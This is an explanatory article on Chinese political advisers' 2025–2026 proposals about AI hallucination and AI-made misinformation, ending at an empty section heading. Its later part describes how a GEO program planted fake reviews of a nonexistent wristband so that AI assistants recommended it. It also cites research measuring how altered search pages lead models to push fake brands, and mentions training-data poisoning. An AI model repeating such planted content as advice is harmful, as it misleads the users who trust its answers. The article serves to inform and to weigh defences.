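# CPPCC proposals on AI hallucination and AI-generated misinformation

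## What is a CPPCC proposal, and why did false AI content become an issue in 2025?

The Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC) is China's top political advisory body. Its National Committee has 2,169 seats and meets in Beijing every March alongside the National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature. The press calls the two meetings the Two Sessions. The March 2025 CPPCC session opened weeks after R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, became popular across the country. Several members proposed ways to limit false answers from AI systems and false material that people make with AI and post online. Most of the remedies involved recording where content came from, putting legal duties on AI services and platforms, or supplying models with data from trusted sources.

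The CPPCC cannot make law. Its members can only ask ministries, regulators and other bodies to act, so what happens to an idea about AI depends a good deal on the procedure for sending it to them.

### Who sits on the CPPCC

The English edition of the CPPCC's *Charter of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference* (2024), which covers revisions up to 2018, defines the body as an organisation of the "patriotic united front", the Communist Party's name for its alliance with groups outside its own ranks. The CPPCC's first working principle is to uphold the Party's leadership. Its three functions are political consultation, democratic oversight, and taking part in the discussion of state affairs. Under the Charter, oversight means only putting forward comments, criticisms or suggestions.

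CPPCC seats go to 34 groupings: the Communist Party, eight smaller parties that accept its leadership, people with no party, mass organisations such as the trade union federation, and sectors such as science, medicine, the arts and the press. Members are nominated on a recommendation, according to iChongqing's *CPPCC members submit proposals* (2022), whereas NPC deputies are elected. The sector system brings in scientists, artists and company founders, some of whom work in the fields their proposals cover.

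### From submission to reply

A proposal (*ti'an*) is a formal written recommendation. An individual member, a party, a mass organisation, a sector or one of the CPPCC's special committees can submit one. Under the CPPCC Guizhou Provincial Committee's *中国人民政治协商会议贵州省委员会提案工作条例* (2024), provincial rules that follow the national ones, a proposals committee examines each text and decides whether to file it. A filed proposal goes to the body responsible for the subject, which answers in writing.

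About one in seven submissions is not filed as a separate proposal. At the March 2026 session, the committee received 5,865 proposals by the deadline, according to the official report in People's Daily, *关于政协十四届四次会议提案审查情况的报告* (2026). It filed 5,005, merged 451 with others and turned the remaining 409 into "opinions and suggestions", a lesser category.

After the session closes, filed proposals go to the bodies responsible for handling them. The 2025 session was due to end on 10 March. On 25 March, Shi Taifeng, a CPPCC vice-chair and member of the Party's Politburo, presided over a meeting on handling that year's proposals, according to Xinhua's *Meeting on handling proposals from annual session of CPPCC National Committee* (2025).

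*99.9% handled* (2025), from the state broadcaster CGTN, explains that every proposal must receive a reply, whether or not it is adopted. This is why official success rates look so high. According to People's Daily, members and groups submitted 5,992 proposals between the March 2025 session and the next one, the committee filed 5,061, and 99.9 per cent of those had received an answer. The percentage counts replies, so a ministry that declines a proposal counts the same as one that rewrites a regulation. The 76 key proposals that the CPPCC selected for supervised handling, about 1.5 per cent of those filed, are a better sign of official interest.

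According to *China's two sessions*, a press release from AAP, government departments dealt with 4,813 CPPCC proposals and 8,783 suggestions from NPC deputies in 2024. They adopted more than 5,000 recommendations and issued over 2,000 policy measures as a result. These last two totals combine CPPCC members' proposals with NPC deputies' suggestions, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate for CPPCC proposals alone.

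### Members and deputies

News coverage often confuses CPPCC members with deputies to the NPC, the legislature. Shine's *The slippery slope*, an article on the 2025 session, quotes four technology executives. Lei Jun of Xiaomi, Liu Qingfeng of iFlytek and Li Dongsheng of TCL are NPC deputies, and only Zhou Hongyi of the security company 360 is a CPPCC member. Much of what readers took for CPPCC proposals on AI that month therefore came from NPC deputies.

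NPC deputies submit their own kinds of documents, suggestions and bills. This comparison draws on NPC Observer's *What Happens to the Delegate Bills Introduced During Annual NPC Sessions?* (2024) and, on legal force, China Daily's *议案与提案 motion&proposal* (2010).

| | CPPCC proposal | NPC suggestion | NPC bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can submit it | One or more members, a party, a mass organisation, a sector or a committee | One deputy | A delegation, or 30 or more deputies |
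| Who deals with it | The body responsible for the subject | Most often a central government agency | The NPC, through its special committees |
| What it can do | Obtain a written reply; never binding | Ask for action, including new legislation | Bind, if the NPC adopts it |

The bill is formally by far the strongest of the three, but the gap is narrower in practice because the NPC has not acted directly on a deputies' legislative bill in four decades, as NPC Observer points out. Special committees forward the bills to ministries and Party bodies, collect their opinions and report at the end of the year. Any influence is indirect, through legislative plans and through drafts that officials are already writing. Bills are also scarce. The nearly 3,000 deputies submitted 269 in March 2025 (Changhao, 2025, *May 2025*).

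AI legislation had already been through this process. In 2024, Fang Yan and other deputies introduced a bill for an artificial intelligence law. Changhao (2025) reported in *February 2025* that the committee in charge replied that the Ministry of Science and Technology had drawn up a "framework draft", and promised to urge the drafters to speed up. Deputies who want a rule on AI therefore often end up waiting for an answer from a ministry, as CPPCC members do from the start.

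### Three problems under one name

"False AI content" covers three different things, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Hallucination is false or unsupported output that a model presents as fact, without anyone intending to deceive. In a well-known New York case, lawyers in an aviation lawsuit filed a document citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, including their case names, docket numbers and judicial opinions. Ma recounts the case in *环球时报研究院邀请多位专家聚焦讨论:人工智能幻觉,怎么破?*, a report on an expert forum that the newspaper Global Times held in 2025. At the forum, Shi Lin of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, divided hallucinations into three types: invented facts, text that contradicts what the model wrote earlier, and pictures that do not match the words describing them. The CPPCC debate was mostly about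 invented facts.

AI-generated false information is false content that somebody makes with AI and circulates. It may be a mistake, but the cases that worry the police are deliberate. *AI in spotlight at China's "two sessions"* (Yao, Zhao and Huang, 2025) reported that swindlers used AI-generated images of the actor Jin Dong to defraud his fans in 2024. The software may have worked exactly as its user wished. Better training data would not have stopped this fraud, nor would a heavier penalty for fraud have removed the invented court decisions.

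Low-quality AI content is mass-produced material of little value that crowds out better material in feeds and search results. Shi's example was "Lin Daiyu uproots a willow". Lin is the frail heroine of the novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*, while the character who uproots a willow is a brawling monk in another classic, *Water Margin*. Shi granted that such material does no direct harm, but feared that years of it online could distort what the next generation believes. That fear is a guess about the future, so it is weaker evidence of harm than the cases of a defrauded fan or a misled court.

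Language models hallucinate because they write by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, based on patterns in their training data and the text so far, and likely wording is not always true. The model also builds on its own early mistakes, so a wrong name can lead to a whole false story.

The three problems make one another worse once people publish a model's output. Suppose a model invents an episode in a painter's life. A user pastes it into an article, in good faith or to attract clicks, and a search engine indexes the article. An AI assistant that searches the web before answering then retrieves the article and repeats the episode, now with a source to cite. Later, a developer may collect the same page as training text for a new model.

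Evidence for the retrieval step is good. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, which places a generated summary above search results, cited an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) opens with this case. The joke was written by a human satirist, but the retrieval step works the same way whoever wrote the page. The training step is less certain. Shao describes a "possibly degenerative" loop in which AI errors pollute later training data. The speakers in Ma's report also treated this loop as a risk, but they did not measure how much it had damaged any Chinese model.

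### The setting in early 2025

DeepSeek made these concerns a topic of daily conversation. Wu Qing, chairman of China's securities regulator, joked at a press conference during the session that anyone who failed to mention DeepSeek seemed behind the times. In its annual work report, the government promised support for large-scale AI models, a term that Yao and colleagues noted had never appeared in the report before. The members who raised the problem of false content therefore did so when political enthusiasm for AI was high and the state wanted it to spread.

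Generative AI products already had many users in China well before R1 appeared. The China Internet Network Information Center, which compiles the country's internet statistics, had counted 230 million by June 2024. Shine put the number at more than 249 million, but gave no date or source.

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. According to Shine, the same statistics body warned that such models make generated text more logically consistent, which makes fabrications harder to spot and could create a "vicious circle" of false information. The internet commentator Lan Xi complained that DeepSeek was ruining the Chinese internet with invented historical narratives and artists' journeys that never took place. In a survey that Ma cited but did not name, inaccurate or false content was the most common complaint about AI applications, at 42.2 per cent.

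Officials were watching deliberate fakes more closely than chatbot errors. The China Internet Joint Rumour-Refuting Platform, an official service that publishes corrections, put rumours involving AI first in its February 2025 roundup of online rumours (Huanqiu, *利用AI造谣扰乱视听 联动整治维护网络清朗*, 2025). After a magnitude 5.0 earthquake in Kuqa, Xinjiang, some accounts used AI to generate pictures that did not match the event and claimed that many houses had collapsed. Other users used AI fire effects to fake fires at schools in Henan, Yunnan and Shanxi, and named several of the schools. Some platforms claimed that AI could predict winning lottery numbers and charged for the service.

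Many of the other rumours in the roundup had no stated connection with AI. Posts about a landslide in Sichuan, for instance, recycled old news, and the platform did not attribute false claims about a biogas explosion in the same province to AI. The roundup shows that people were using AI to fake disasters in the weeks before the session. However, the platform did not say how many of the listed rumours involved AI, and the list cannot show what share of all online falsehoods did. It also contains no clear case of hallucination, where a chatbot misled a user who had asked an honest question.

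### The rules already in force

China had regulated AI content for two years by then. The deep synthesis provisions cover technology that generates or alters text, images, audio and video. They took effect on 10 January 2023 and required labels on AI-generated content, as the legal scholar Zhang Linghan noted in Ma's report. The provisions also forbid providers and users from using these tools to make or spread fake news. A provider that discovers false information made with its service must refute it, keep a record and report it to the authorities.

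The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services followed on 15 August 2023 and apply to services open to the public in mainland China. They prohibit "false and harmful information" along with other unlawful content, but are softer on accuracy. An April 2023 draft required generated content to be true and accurate, while the final text requires providers to take effective measures to make their output more accurate and reliable. Providers must also work to improve the truthfulness and accuracy of their training data.

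Deliberate fakery was therefore already unlawful before any CPPCC member spoke about it in 2025, and local police fined or detained people who had spread the earthquake rumours, according to Huanqiu. Providers had to try to reduce hallucination, but neither set of rules specified an error rate or a test that a model had to pass. Neither text had a specific rule for low-quality content. The labelling requirements came closest, but Zhang observed that a label shows which content a machine made, not how good it is. The more detailed labelling measures that regulators issued after the March 2025 session work on the same principle.

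## What did members ask for, and where did they disagree?

At the March 2025 session, most CPPCC members who spoke about false AI content wanted more control over it. They asked for new regulations, better data, accountable platforms and tougher punishment for people who use AI to deceive. But Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, wanted regulators to tolerate some hallucination, because he believed strict accuracy rules would make models less creative.

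The main disagreement is over how much a developer should have to do about a model's errors. The members who wanted more control mostly had deliberate fakes in mind, while Zhou was talking about companies whose models make mistakes. He did not defend fraud, and as far as the press reported, the others did not want regulators to shut down a chatbot over one wrong answer.

### What members planned and what they submitted

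On 4 March, the day the CPPCC session opened, the Financial Associated Press reporter Fu counted nearly ten deputies and members with suggestions on AI safety. Other members' AI proposals were about growth. Zhang Yunquan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, for example, called for more high-end computing centres.

Much of the coverage appeared before members had submitted anything. Fu wrote only that Gan Huatian and Hainizat Tohuti planned to submit proposals. There is slightly better evidence that two company founders submitted theirs. Zhou spoke of "my proposal this year", and Du (2025), in *AI pioneer proposes enhanced data security measures*, wrote that Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the security company Qi An Xin, had made proposals on AI security. But the CPPCC's proposals committee does not file every submission, and none of these reporters recorded its decision, so no proposal in the table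 is known to have been filed.

| Member | Year | Problem | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan Huatian | 2025 | AI-generated false information | Data screening and review, blockchain tracing | Planned proposal |
| Hainizat Tohuti | 2025 | AI-generated false information | Quick legislation, platform accountability | Planned proposal |
| Li Xiaoxuan | 2025 | AI crime | Fast and heavy punishment | Headline |
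| Jin Dong | 2025 | Impersonation fraud | Industry rules for AI | Remarks at the session |
| Lü Hongbing | 2025 | Deepfake scams, harmful chatbots | Regulations on generative AI | Planned suggestion, interview |
| Jiang Yajun | 2025 | AI translation errors | Higher educational standards | Group discussion |
| Zhou Hongyi | 2025 | Accuracy rules that limit creativity | Tolerance of ordinary errors | Own reference to a proposal |
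| Qi Xiangdong | 2025 | Attacks on models, poisoned data | Mandatory security requirements | Interview; press report of AI security proposals |
| Qi Xiangdong | 2026 | Poisoned data and hallucination in robots | Dedicated protection, data monitoring | Interview |
| Wang Jing | 2026 | Distorted data, biased algorithms | Common ethics code, ethics reviews | Interview |
| Xu Kun | 2026 | "Intellectual laziness" in students | Guidance on using AI | Remarks to reporters |

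### Tracing, platform accountability and punishment

Gan Huatian, a professor at Sichuan University's West China Hospital, made the most technical proposal. According to The World of Chinese's *Viral Two Sessions Proposals of 2025* (2025), he suggested stricter screening and review of data, and the use of blockchain to make data traceable and hard to alter. A blockchain is a shared ledger in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so changes to old entries are detectable. If a company logged an image when its software created it, an investigator could later check where the image came from and whether someone had edited it.

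Gan wanted to trace the source of AI-generated false information, so the blockchain is mainly a tool against fakes. Screening data might also reduce hallucination if it covered the text used to train models, but the magazine did not specify which data he meant.

Hainizat Tohuti is vice-president of a Xinjiang association for the "new social strata", a Party term for groups such as private-sector professionals and freelancers. His planned proposal had almost the same title as Gan's, but he wanted lawmakers and platforms to act. Global Times' *NPC deputies, CPPCC members call for stronger governance on AI deepfakes* (2025), which spells his name Enzat Tohti, lists his requests as quick legislation, tighter supervision and greater accountability for platforms. Tohuti warned that AI-generated false information could also violate privacy and intellectual property rights.

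The newspaper's example was a set of images of a "buried boy" that circulated after a magnitude 6.8 earthquake struck Dingri County in Tibet on 7 January 2025. Cybersecurity authorities noticed anomalies in the images, investigated, and confirmed that they were AI-generated. But the deep synthesis provisions already prohibited using AI to make fake news, and Global Times did not report what gap Tohuti wanted a new law to fill.

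Li Xiaoxuan, vice-president of the China Association for Non-Government Education, recommended that the authorities crack down on AI crime quickly and heavily, according to a Sina Finance headline of 5 March. OECD's *Chinese Lawmakers Urge Stronger Measures Against AI-Generated Misinformation* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists the article with a machine-written note that mentions fraud, fake news and privacy violations. The headline and note don't show which offences Li meant or how much heavier he thought the penalties should be.

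The same entry lists a headline about Zhang Kaili, an actress and CPPCC member who wanted a stronger campaign against AI "magic edits" of classic films and television series, and better content review by platforms. Of the 2025 requests, hers is the most closely related to the problem of low-quality AI content.

Swindlers had used the likeness of the actor Jin Dong, a CPPCC member, to defraud his fans. During the session he denounced "heinous acts and crimes" and called for industry rules on AI applications, Yao and colleagues reported.

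### A regulation before a law

Lü Hongbing, a partner at Grandall Law Firm and supervisor general of the All-China Lawyers Association, gave a more detailed plan. Before the session, he argued that making a law is slow and difficult while AI changes quickly, according to Global Times' *Multiple lawmakers, political advisors focus on AI-related topics* (2025). He therefore wanted to start with administrative regulations from the State Council, China's cabinet. These rank below a law passed by the NPC but above ministry-level rules such as the 2023 Interim Measures, so Lü's plan would have strengthened the existing rules without waiting for a general AI law.

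In Global Times' *It’s imperative to ramp up generative AI legislation to support tech innovation* (2025), Lü called this approach "small, fast, and agile". His examples, some from legal practice, included families who asked whether a dead relative's former employer could lawfully make an AI video of the person, and fraudsters who imitated the faces and voices of "old classmates". He also worried about chatbots that held violent or sexually suggestive conversations with children.

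The regulations would define the rights and duties of developers, service providers, users, regulators and the public. Developers would have to filter and classify their training data. If a model had already learned inappropriate material, they would have to erase the data's influence or retrain the model on a cleaner set. Human reviewers would recheck flagged content.

Lü wanted the regulations to centre on "socialist core values", the state's official list of moral and political values. His filter would therefore screen for more than accuracy, but it could miss factual errors, such as the wrong date for a battle, in text that is lawful, decent and politically acceptable. Much of his plan would do more for children's safety than for the accuracy of chatbots' answers.

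He was more lenient on copyright. He argued that requiring permission for every dataset would be impractical and could hinder innovation, so developers should instead pay royalties when they use protected work commercially. Lü and Zhou both worried about the burden of rules on developers, but Lü still wanted to write developers' duties into binding regulations.

### Zhou Hongyi's case for tolerance

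*四位全国政协委员畅谈2025科技新趋势* (马, 樊 and colleagues, 2025) contains Zhou's fullest account of his position. He argued that hallucination is an inherent feature of large models that nobody can eliminate. He believed it comes from the same ability that makes the models seem clever, which is connecting unrelated ideas and reasoning about them, so a model that never hallucinated would not be clever. He expected scientific research to depend on this kind of imagination, and considered it extremely important for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks.

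China Daily's *Two sessions* (2025) reports that Zhou therefore argued the state should not restrict models' creativity simply for the sake of accuracy. He gave the example of the "safe harbour" principle in internet law, which protects a platform from liability for material that its users post, provided that it removes unlawful items once it learns of them. He wanted similar flexibility for large models and the products that companies build on them. If hallucination led to an ordinary mistake, he thought regulators should let the company correct itself instead of immediately shutting the service down or removing it from sale. He hoped that more companies would then repeat DeepSeek's success.

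Zhou did call hallucination a very serious problem in medicine, law and finance, which need a high degree of accuracy. He also warned that false output could mislead people who were making policy, interpreting legislation or making business decisions. His technical remedy was retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up relevant material and uses it to answer. He suggested checking output against specialist knowledge bases and current information from the web.

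His argument is strongest on enforcement. If every large model hallucinates, a regulator that closed services over isolated errors could close any of them, so its choice of targets would be more or less arbitrary. Chinese regulators had already accepted part of this reasoning when they softened the accuracy requirement in the 2023 Interim Measures.

The claim about creativity is weaker. A scientist can use a model's strange suggestion as a hypothesis, so long as the model presents it as a suggestion. The New York lawyers got into trouble because ChatGPT presented invented court decisions as real ones. A researcher would lose nothing if models stopped producing that kind of output. Zhou's support for RAG also suggests that he thinks developers can make answers more accurate without destroying a model's usefulness. He gave no measurement of how much a given accuracy rule would reduce creativity.

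The safe harbour comparison is also imperfect. A video platform hosts material made by others and cannot inspect all of it beforehand, whereas a chatbot's answer comes from the company's own system. The company therefore can't argue that a third party wrote the material, though there may be other good reasons to give it time to fix a mistake.

It is also unclear what Zhou would count as an ordinary mistake. He named sectors, but people often ask general-purpose chatbots medical and legal questions. He did not explain whether a wrong drug dose from one of these would be an ordinary error by a consumer product or a serious error in medicine. Liu Zhongjun, an orthopaedic surgeon and NPC deputy, told Global Times before the session that the accuracy of AI in medical treatment must be guaranteed. If Zhou's account of how models work is right, no developer could guarantee this, so hospitals would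 need doctors to check the output.

Zhou also has a commercial interest. His company, 360, sells both AI and security products, so lenient treatment of AI errors would reduce its legal risk. In the same interview he asked the government to support leading companies that offer complete "security + AI" solutions, a description that fits 360 well. He also proposed an industry alliance that would test security products and promote them to a wider market. The title of Global Times' *‘Using AI to secure AI’ in large language model applications* (2025) comes from his slogan for the approach.

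Zhou stood to gain from the policy he recommended, though that doesn't make him wrong about hallucination. He also described the danger differently depending on the subject. He first listed hallucination among the problems that conventional security cannot solve, and warned that a fault in one part of a company's AI system could spread through its whole operation. When he turned to regulation, he argued that hallucination was not entirely a safety problem.

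Lü would have a regulation require the developer of a faulty model to clean the data and, if necessary, retrain the model, while Zhou would let the developer choose the repair. Neither explained what a regulator should do when a company corrects an error and the model makes it again.

### Users who can spot the mistake

Jiang Yajun, a translation scholar and former vice-president of Xi'an International Studies University, focused on the person using the model. *AI translation errors highlight need for higher education reform* (Zhao, 2025) reports what he told a group discussion on 7 March. When Jiang first used ChatGPT for translation, it often misread Chinese. He attributed this to training material that was mostly English and to Chinese sentences that join clauses with commas. The model also struggled with how Chinese historians divide the past into periods such as slave society and feudal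 society, because Western histories do not use the same scheme.

Jiang concluded that people need a higher standard of education because of AI. To correct an AI translation, a user must notice the error and then write a prompt precise enough to fix it. Someone who can read only the English version may find it fluent and not realize that it mistranslates the original. Jiang wanted universities to put critical thinking ahead of definitions and textbook knowledge.

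His evidence is one expert's experience with early versions of a product, so it is a poor guide to how often current models mistranslate. But his argument does not depend on the error rate, because as mistakes become rarer and more fluent, finding the ones that remain takes more knowledge. In practice, universities need years to train better readers, and most tourists who use translation apps will never learn enough to catch the mistakes.

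### The best-known demands came from the NPC

Sixth Tone listed deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people, among the most debated topics of the 2025 Two Sessions. Hashtags about these topics drew hundreds of millions of views on the social media platform Weibo. The most prominent demands on deepfakes and AI video came from three business executives who are NPC deputies:

- Lei Jun of Xiaomi asked for a dedicated law on AI face swapping and voice cloning. The subject was personal for him, since a series of videos had imitated his voice the previous October, as Cao (2025), in *Guardrails needed for AI growth*, reported.
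- Li Dongsheng of TCL wanted detailed labelling rules and clear penalties for AI services that failed to label their output. He suggested announcing the penalties early but delaying their use, so that companies had time to prepare.
- Zhong Zheng, a vice-president of the appliance maker Midea, wanted compulsory warnings on AI-generated videos, with both software and human reviewers checking them.

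Fu wrote several paragraphs about each of these deputies, but only about a sentence each about Gan and Tohuti. Much of the difference is probably due to the executives' fame and their companies.

### March 2026: robots, ethics and students

Qi Xiangdong's concerns changed most visibly between the two sessions. In 2025 he worried about companies that had installed their own copies of DeepSeek. He told Fu that nearly 90 per cent of the servers running them had no security measures. He also warned that insiders could poison training data by planting false or malicious material so that a model learns the wrong thing. He wanted mandatory security requirements for large models.

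A year later, in an interview with the trade newspaper China Electronics News published on 10 March 2026, Qi discussed robots. He said that poisoned data, contaminated databases and hallucination could all confuse a robot's "brain" and distort its decisions. Attackers could also get in through its software and hardware suppliers and make it perform dangerous actions, or hijack its signals from close by. Unlike a chatbot's false statement, which does harm only if somebody believes it, a robot's false judgement can lead to action before anyone has had the chance to doubt it.

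Qi proposed security protection designed for robots, continuous monitoring and access control for data, and better skills in detecting, tracing and blocking attacks. These measures suit poisoning, which involves an attacker, but would do much less about hallucination, which can occur even when the data are clean and there has been no attack. Like Zhou, Qi was describing a market that his own company serves. He told the newspaper that Qi An Xin had already developed a defence system for robots and was running penetration tests, in which security staff attack a system to find its weaknesses.

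Wang Jing, chief executive of the Newland technology group, told the same newspaper that ethical rules had fallen behind AI development, and listed distorted data, discriminatory algorithms and misuse among the risks. Wang wanted a common ethics code covering AI from research to use, ethics reviews, and evaluations of researchers that counted risk control as well as technical results. Wang also called for a crackdown on misuse, along with a mechanism for tolerating and correcting ethical failures. This mechanism resembles Zhou's idea of a chance to self-correct, although Wang did not apply it specifically to hallucination.

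Xu Kun, president of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told reporters on 11 March that students should learn to use AI rationally and avoid "intellectual laziness", according to Xinhua's *CPPCC member warns against 'intellectual laziness' as AI reshapes education* (2026). Xu worried that students who relied on AI might never learn enough to correct it, which Jiang had wanted users to be able to do.

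### Polluted search results and authoritative data

No documented proposal from a CPPCC member or one of the eight smaller parties in 2025 or 2026 deals specifically with AI-polluted search results, the protection of public knowledge, or a supply of authoritative data to prevent hallucination. One may well exist, because newspapers describe only a few of the proposals that the committee files each year.

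Some members wanted better data but did not present it mainly as a cure for false answers. Li Jinghong, a Tsinghua University professor, planned to propose an AI promotion law in 2025 to create better conditions for innovation. The law would deal with, among other things, the inadequate supply and protection of high-quality data. In 2026 He Han, chairman of the digital company Tianyu, proposed a national open-source platform with large collections of high-quality text in Chinese and other languages to make China more competitive in AI.

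The clearest warning about hallucinated content in 2025 came from a member of the legislature, Liu Qingfeng of iFlytek. Shine reported that he raised the problem of "data hallucinations" in models such as DeepSeek.

In August 2026, the Henan committee of the China Democratic League, one of the smaller parties, reported that several of its public opinion submissions contained cases and data that AI had fabricated, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Undermines Public Opinion Reports in Henan* (2026), a machine-written database entry. The people who sent them had not checked the material properly. The committee responded with stricter content review and reporting standards. These submissions inform officials about public concerns and are not CPPCC proposals, but people who draft proposals use AI too. Zhao Xiaoguang, a CPPCC member and AI researcher, told Yao and colleagues in 2025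 that AI was "like a librarian" when he researched his proposals, and that he used it with great caution.

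## Would tracing, platform duties and authoritative data solve the problem?

On 15 March 2026 the state broadcaster, China Central Television (CCTV), showed how to make AI assistants recommend a product that did not exist, a smart wristband called Apollo-9 (some English reports call it a smartwatch). The segment ran in CCTV's annual consumer-rights programme, a year after CPPCC members made most of their proposals on false AI content. It is a useful test of the remedies they proposed, because the false claims began as web articles posted through ordinary publishing accounts, and a chatbot then repeated them as advice.

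### How Apollo-9 got into the answers

The method was generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means publishing or shaping web content so that AI assistants repeat it. A company can do this honestly, for example by making an accurate product page easier for software to read. Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?* reproduces the text of the CCTV segment, in which an industry insider bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimisation System on a shopping site. He entered details of an imaginary wristband, Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black-hole-level" battery life. The program wrote more than ten promotional articles, with invented customer feedback and a score that ranked the wristband first in its industry.

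The program then posted two of the articles through accounts that the insider had set up. Two hours later he asked an AI model what the Apollo-9 was like. Its answer, based on an article from that morning, repeated the quantum sensor and battery claims and described the wristband as suitable for older people and health enthusiasts.

That answer was fairly easy to get because the question named a product that only the insider had written about. For a harder test, he published eight "expert reviews", two "industry rankings" and one "user review" within three days, all written by the same program, and then asked for a health wristband without naming one. Two AI models recommended Apollo-9 and ranked it near the top. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, wrote that two models were recommending it "within hours", which conflates the two stages.

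CCTV did not name the models or say how many others ignored the articles, so the segment shows that the trick can work but not how often. ByteDance told Cheng's newspaper that its chatbot Doubao was unaffected by such systems. Alibaba said the core reasoning of its Qwen model was unaffected, but that doesn't really address the problem, because the articles got in through web search and a model that reasons well can still rely on a fake review.

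*One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) measured how often altered web pages lead AI models to recommend a fake brand. Luo and Chen saved real search results for 225 products, replaced the leading brand in some of the pages with an invented one, and gave the pages to 12 models. When they altered the top three pages, the models recommended the fake brand in 13.3 to 73.8 per cent of cases, depending on the model. A single altered page in first place led the weakest models to recommend it 27 per cent of the time, but the same page lower down had almost no effect. Models recommended fake brands most often for restaurants and least often for phones and computers, where they already knew the real brands.

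Luo and Chen inserted the fakes directly into the search results, so their figures don't account for the difficulty of getting a page ranked. Ranking is harder for crude spam than for text written to target AI assistants. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026) cites a finding that retrieval systems filter out 98.2 per cent of traditional search spam, while tactics aimed at language models still get through. In Luo and Chen's sample, more than half of the first-ranked pages came from sites where any account holder can post.

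Demand for GEO services is strong. One provider told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year. Three-month subscriptions cost from 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about 520 to 4,765 US dollars), according to China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media. The head of the company behind Liqing admitted on camera that GEO firms were "poisoning" AI, and said every business hoped to be the only one doing it.

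### What a record of origin can prove

Gan Huatian wanted to use a blockchain to make data traceable. Engineers would probably combine it with signed metadata and watermarks, because each fails in a different way.

Signed metadata is a description attached to a file. The best-known version is Content Credentials, a standard from the industry coalition C2PA. A camera or an AI image generator records how it made the file, computes a digital fingerprint of the contents, and signs the record with a cryptographic key. Editing software can add an entry for each later change. Anyone who receives the file can recompute the fingerprint and check the signature. The check should fail if someone has tampered with the picture or the record.

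A successful check tells the reader who signed the file and what they claimed about it, but it cannot confirm the claim. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a study by C2PA co-founder Microsoft, warns that valid provenance data does not prove that content is true. A staged photograph, for example, can have an accurate provenance record.

The record is also easy to lose. Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip it, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A platform could distrust every file without a record, but *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that honest content would then need one too. Ordinary photographs taken by millions of people with older phones would be treated as suspect.

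A provenance record may mislead even when it is intact. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) analysed the C2PA specifications and found that they did not meet their own security goals. In one case, a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one checking tool still accepted the signature while another rejected it. The researchers also changed the location data in a photograph from a Google phone, and the checking tool did not detect the change. The paper describes the standard as promising but advises against relying on it for journalism or legal evidence.

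A watermark is embedded in the content itself. An encoder makes imperceptible changes to an image, sound or video, and a decoder later reads a pattern from them. The pattern holds little information, often just a reference number, but it can survive changes that would remove metadata. If somebody takes a screenshot of a signed image, an investigator may still be able to use the number to find a full record stored elsewhere. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) therefore recommends combining watermarks with signed metadata.

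A blockchain stores the file's fingerprint, a date and an account name in a shared ledger outside the file, so the entry remains if someone deletes the file's metadata. Pasion (2026), in *Blockchain as a Tool for Ensuring Authenticity*, proposes using it to complement metadata. But an ordinary fingerprint changes completely if one comma changes, so an edited copy no longer matches its entry. A ledger entry also doesn't show whether the file's content is true.

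Text is the hardest material to trace, and the Apollo-9 campaign relied on articles. Young and colleagues note that signed metadata works only for text in formats that can carry it, such as PDF and Office files. Copying a paragraph from a chatbot into a web form leaves the metadata behind. Text watermarks favour certain word choices, so paraphrasing can remove them, and they are unreliable in short passages. Meng Lu of Wuhan University raised a similar concern about China's own labels in Guangming Daily's *“人工智能污染”来袭，如何应对* (2026), warning that people can delete a visible label and that rewriting, screenshots and reposting across platforms make the origin hard to prove.

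If every record had survived, the Apollo-9 articles would have carried an accurate note that the Liqing program wrote them and the insider's accounts posted them, but they would still have described a wristband that does not exist. The note would have been useful, though. GEO sellers told CCTV that they publish from many angles because models cross-check sources. A search system that could detect that one program wrote for all eight "experts" could count them as a single source, and regulators would know whom to question. Tracing helps much less with hallucination, because a user who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot already knows where it came from.

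### What platforms can catch

Hainizat Tohuti asked for greater accountability from platforms. In the Apollo-9 case, those platforms could be the sites that hosted the articles, the AI services that repeated them, or both. A hosting site would have to find the false articles among everything else its users posted that day, which is difficult even with a good detector.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 posts, 100,000 contain false AI content. A detector catches 95 per cent of the false posts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. It therefore catches 95,000 false posts, misses 5,000 and wrongly flags 45,000 other posts. Nearly one in three of its 140,000 flags is a mistake.

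The proportion gets worse when false content is rarer:

| Result for 1,000,000 posts | 100,000 are false | 10,000 are false |
|---|---|---|
| False posts caught | 95,000 | 9,500 |
| False posts missed | 5,000 | 500 |
| Other posts wrongly flagged | 45,000 | 49,500 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 32% | 84% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but the second has far more harmless posts for it to flag by mistake. If the platform deletes every flagged post, it removes tens of thousands of legitimate ones. Having people check the flags first, at one minute each, would take more than 2,300 hours for the first column.

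The example is also optimistic in assuming that software can recognise falsehood. Many detectors only estimate whether a machine wrote the text, so they might flag a careful article drafted with AI and would miss a lie typed by hand. Meng told Guangming Daily that misjudgements are common and that people keep adapting their content to evade detection. Platforms can get better results from narrower duties, such as checking accounts that publish dozens of similar reviews or answering complaints quickly.

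### The 100,000 yuan promise

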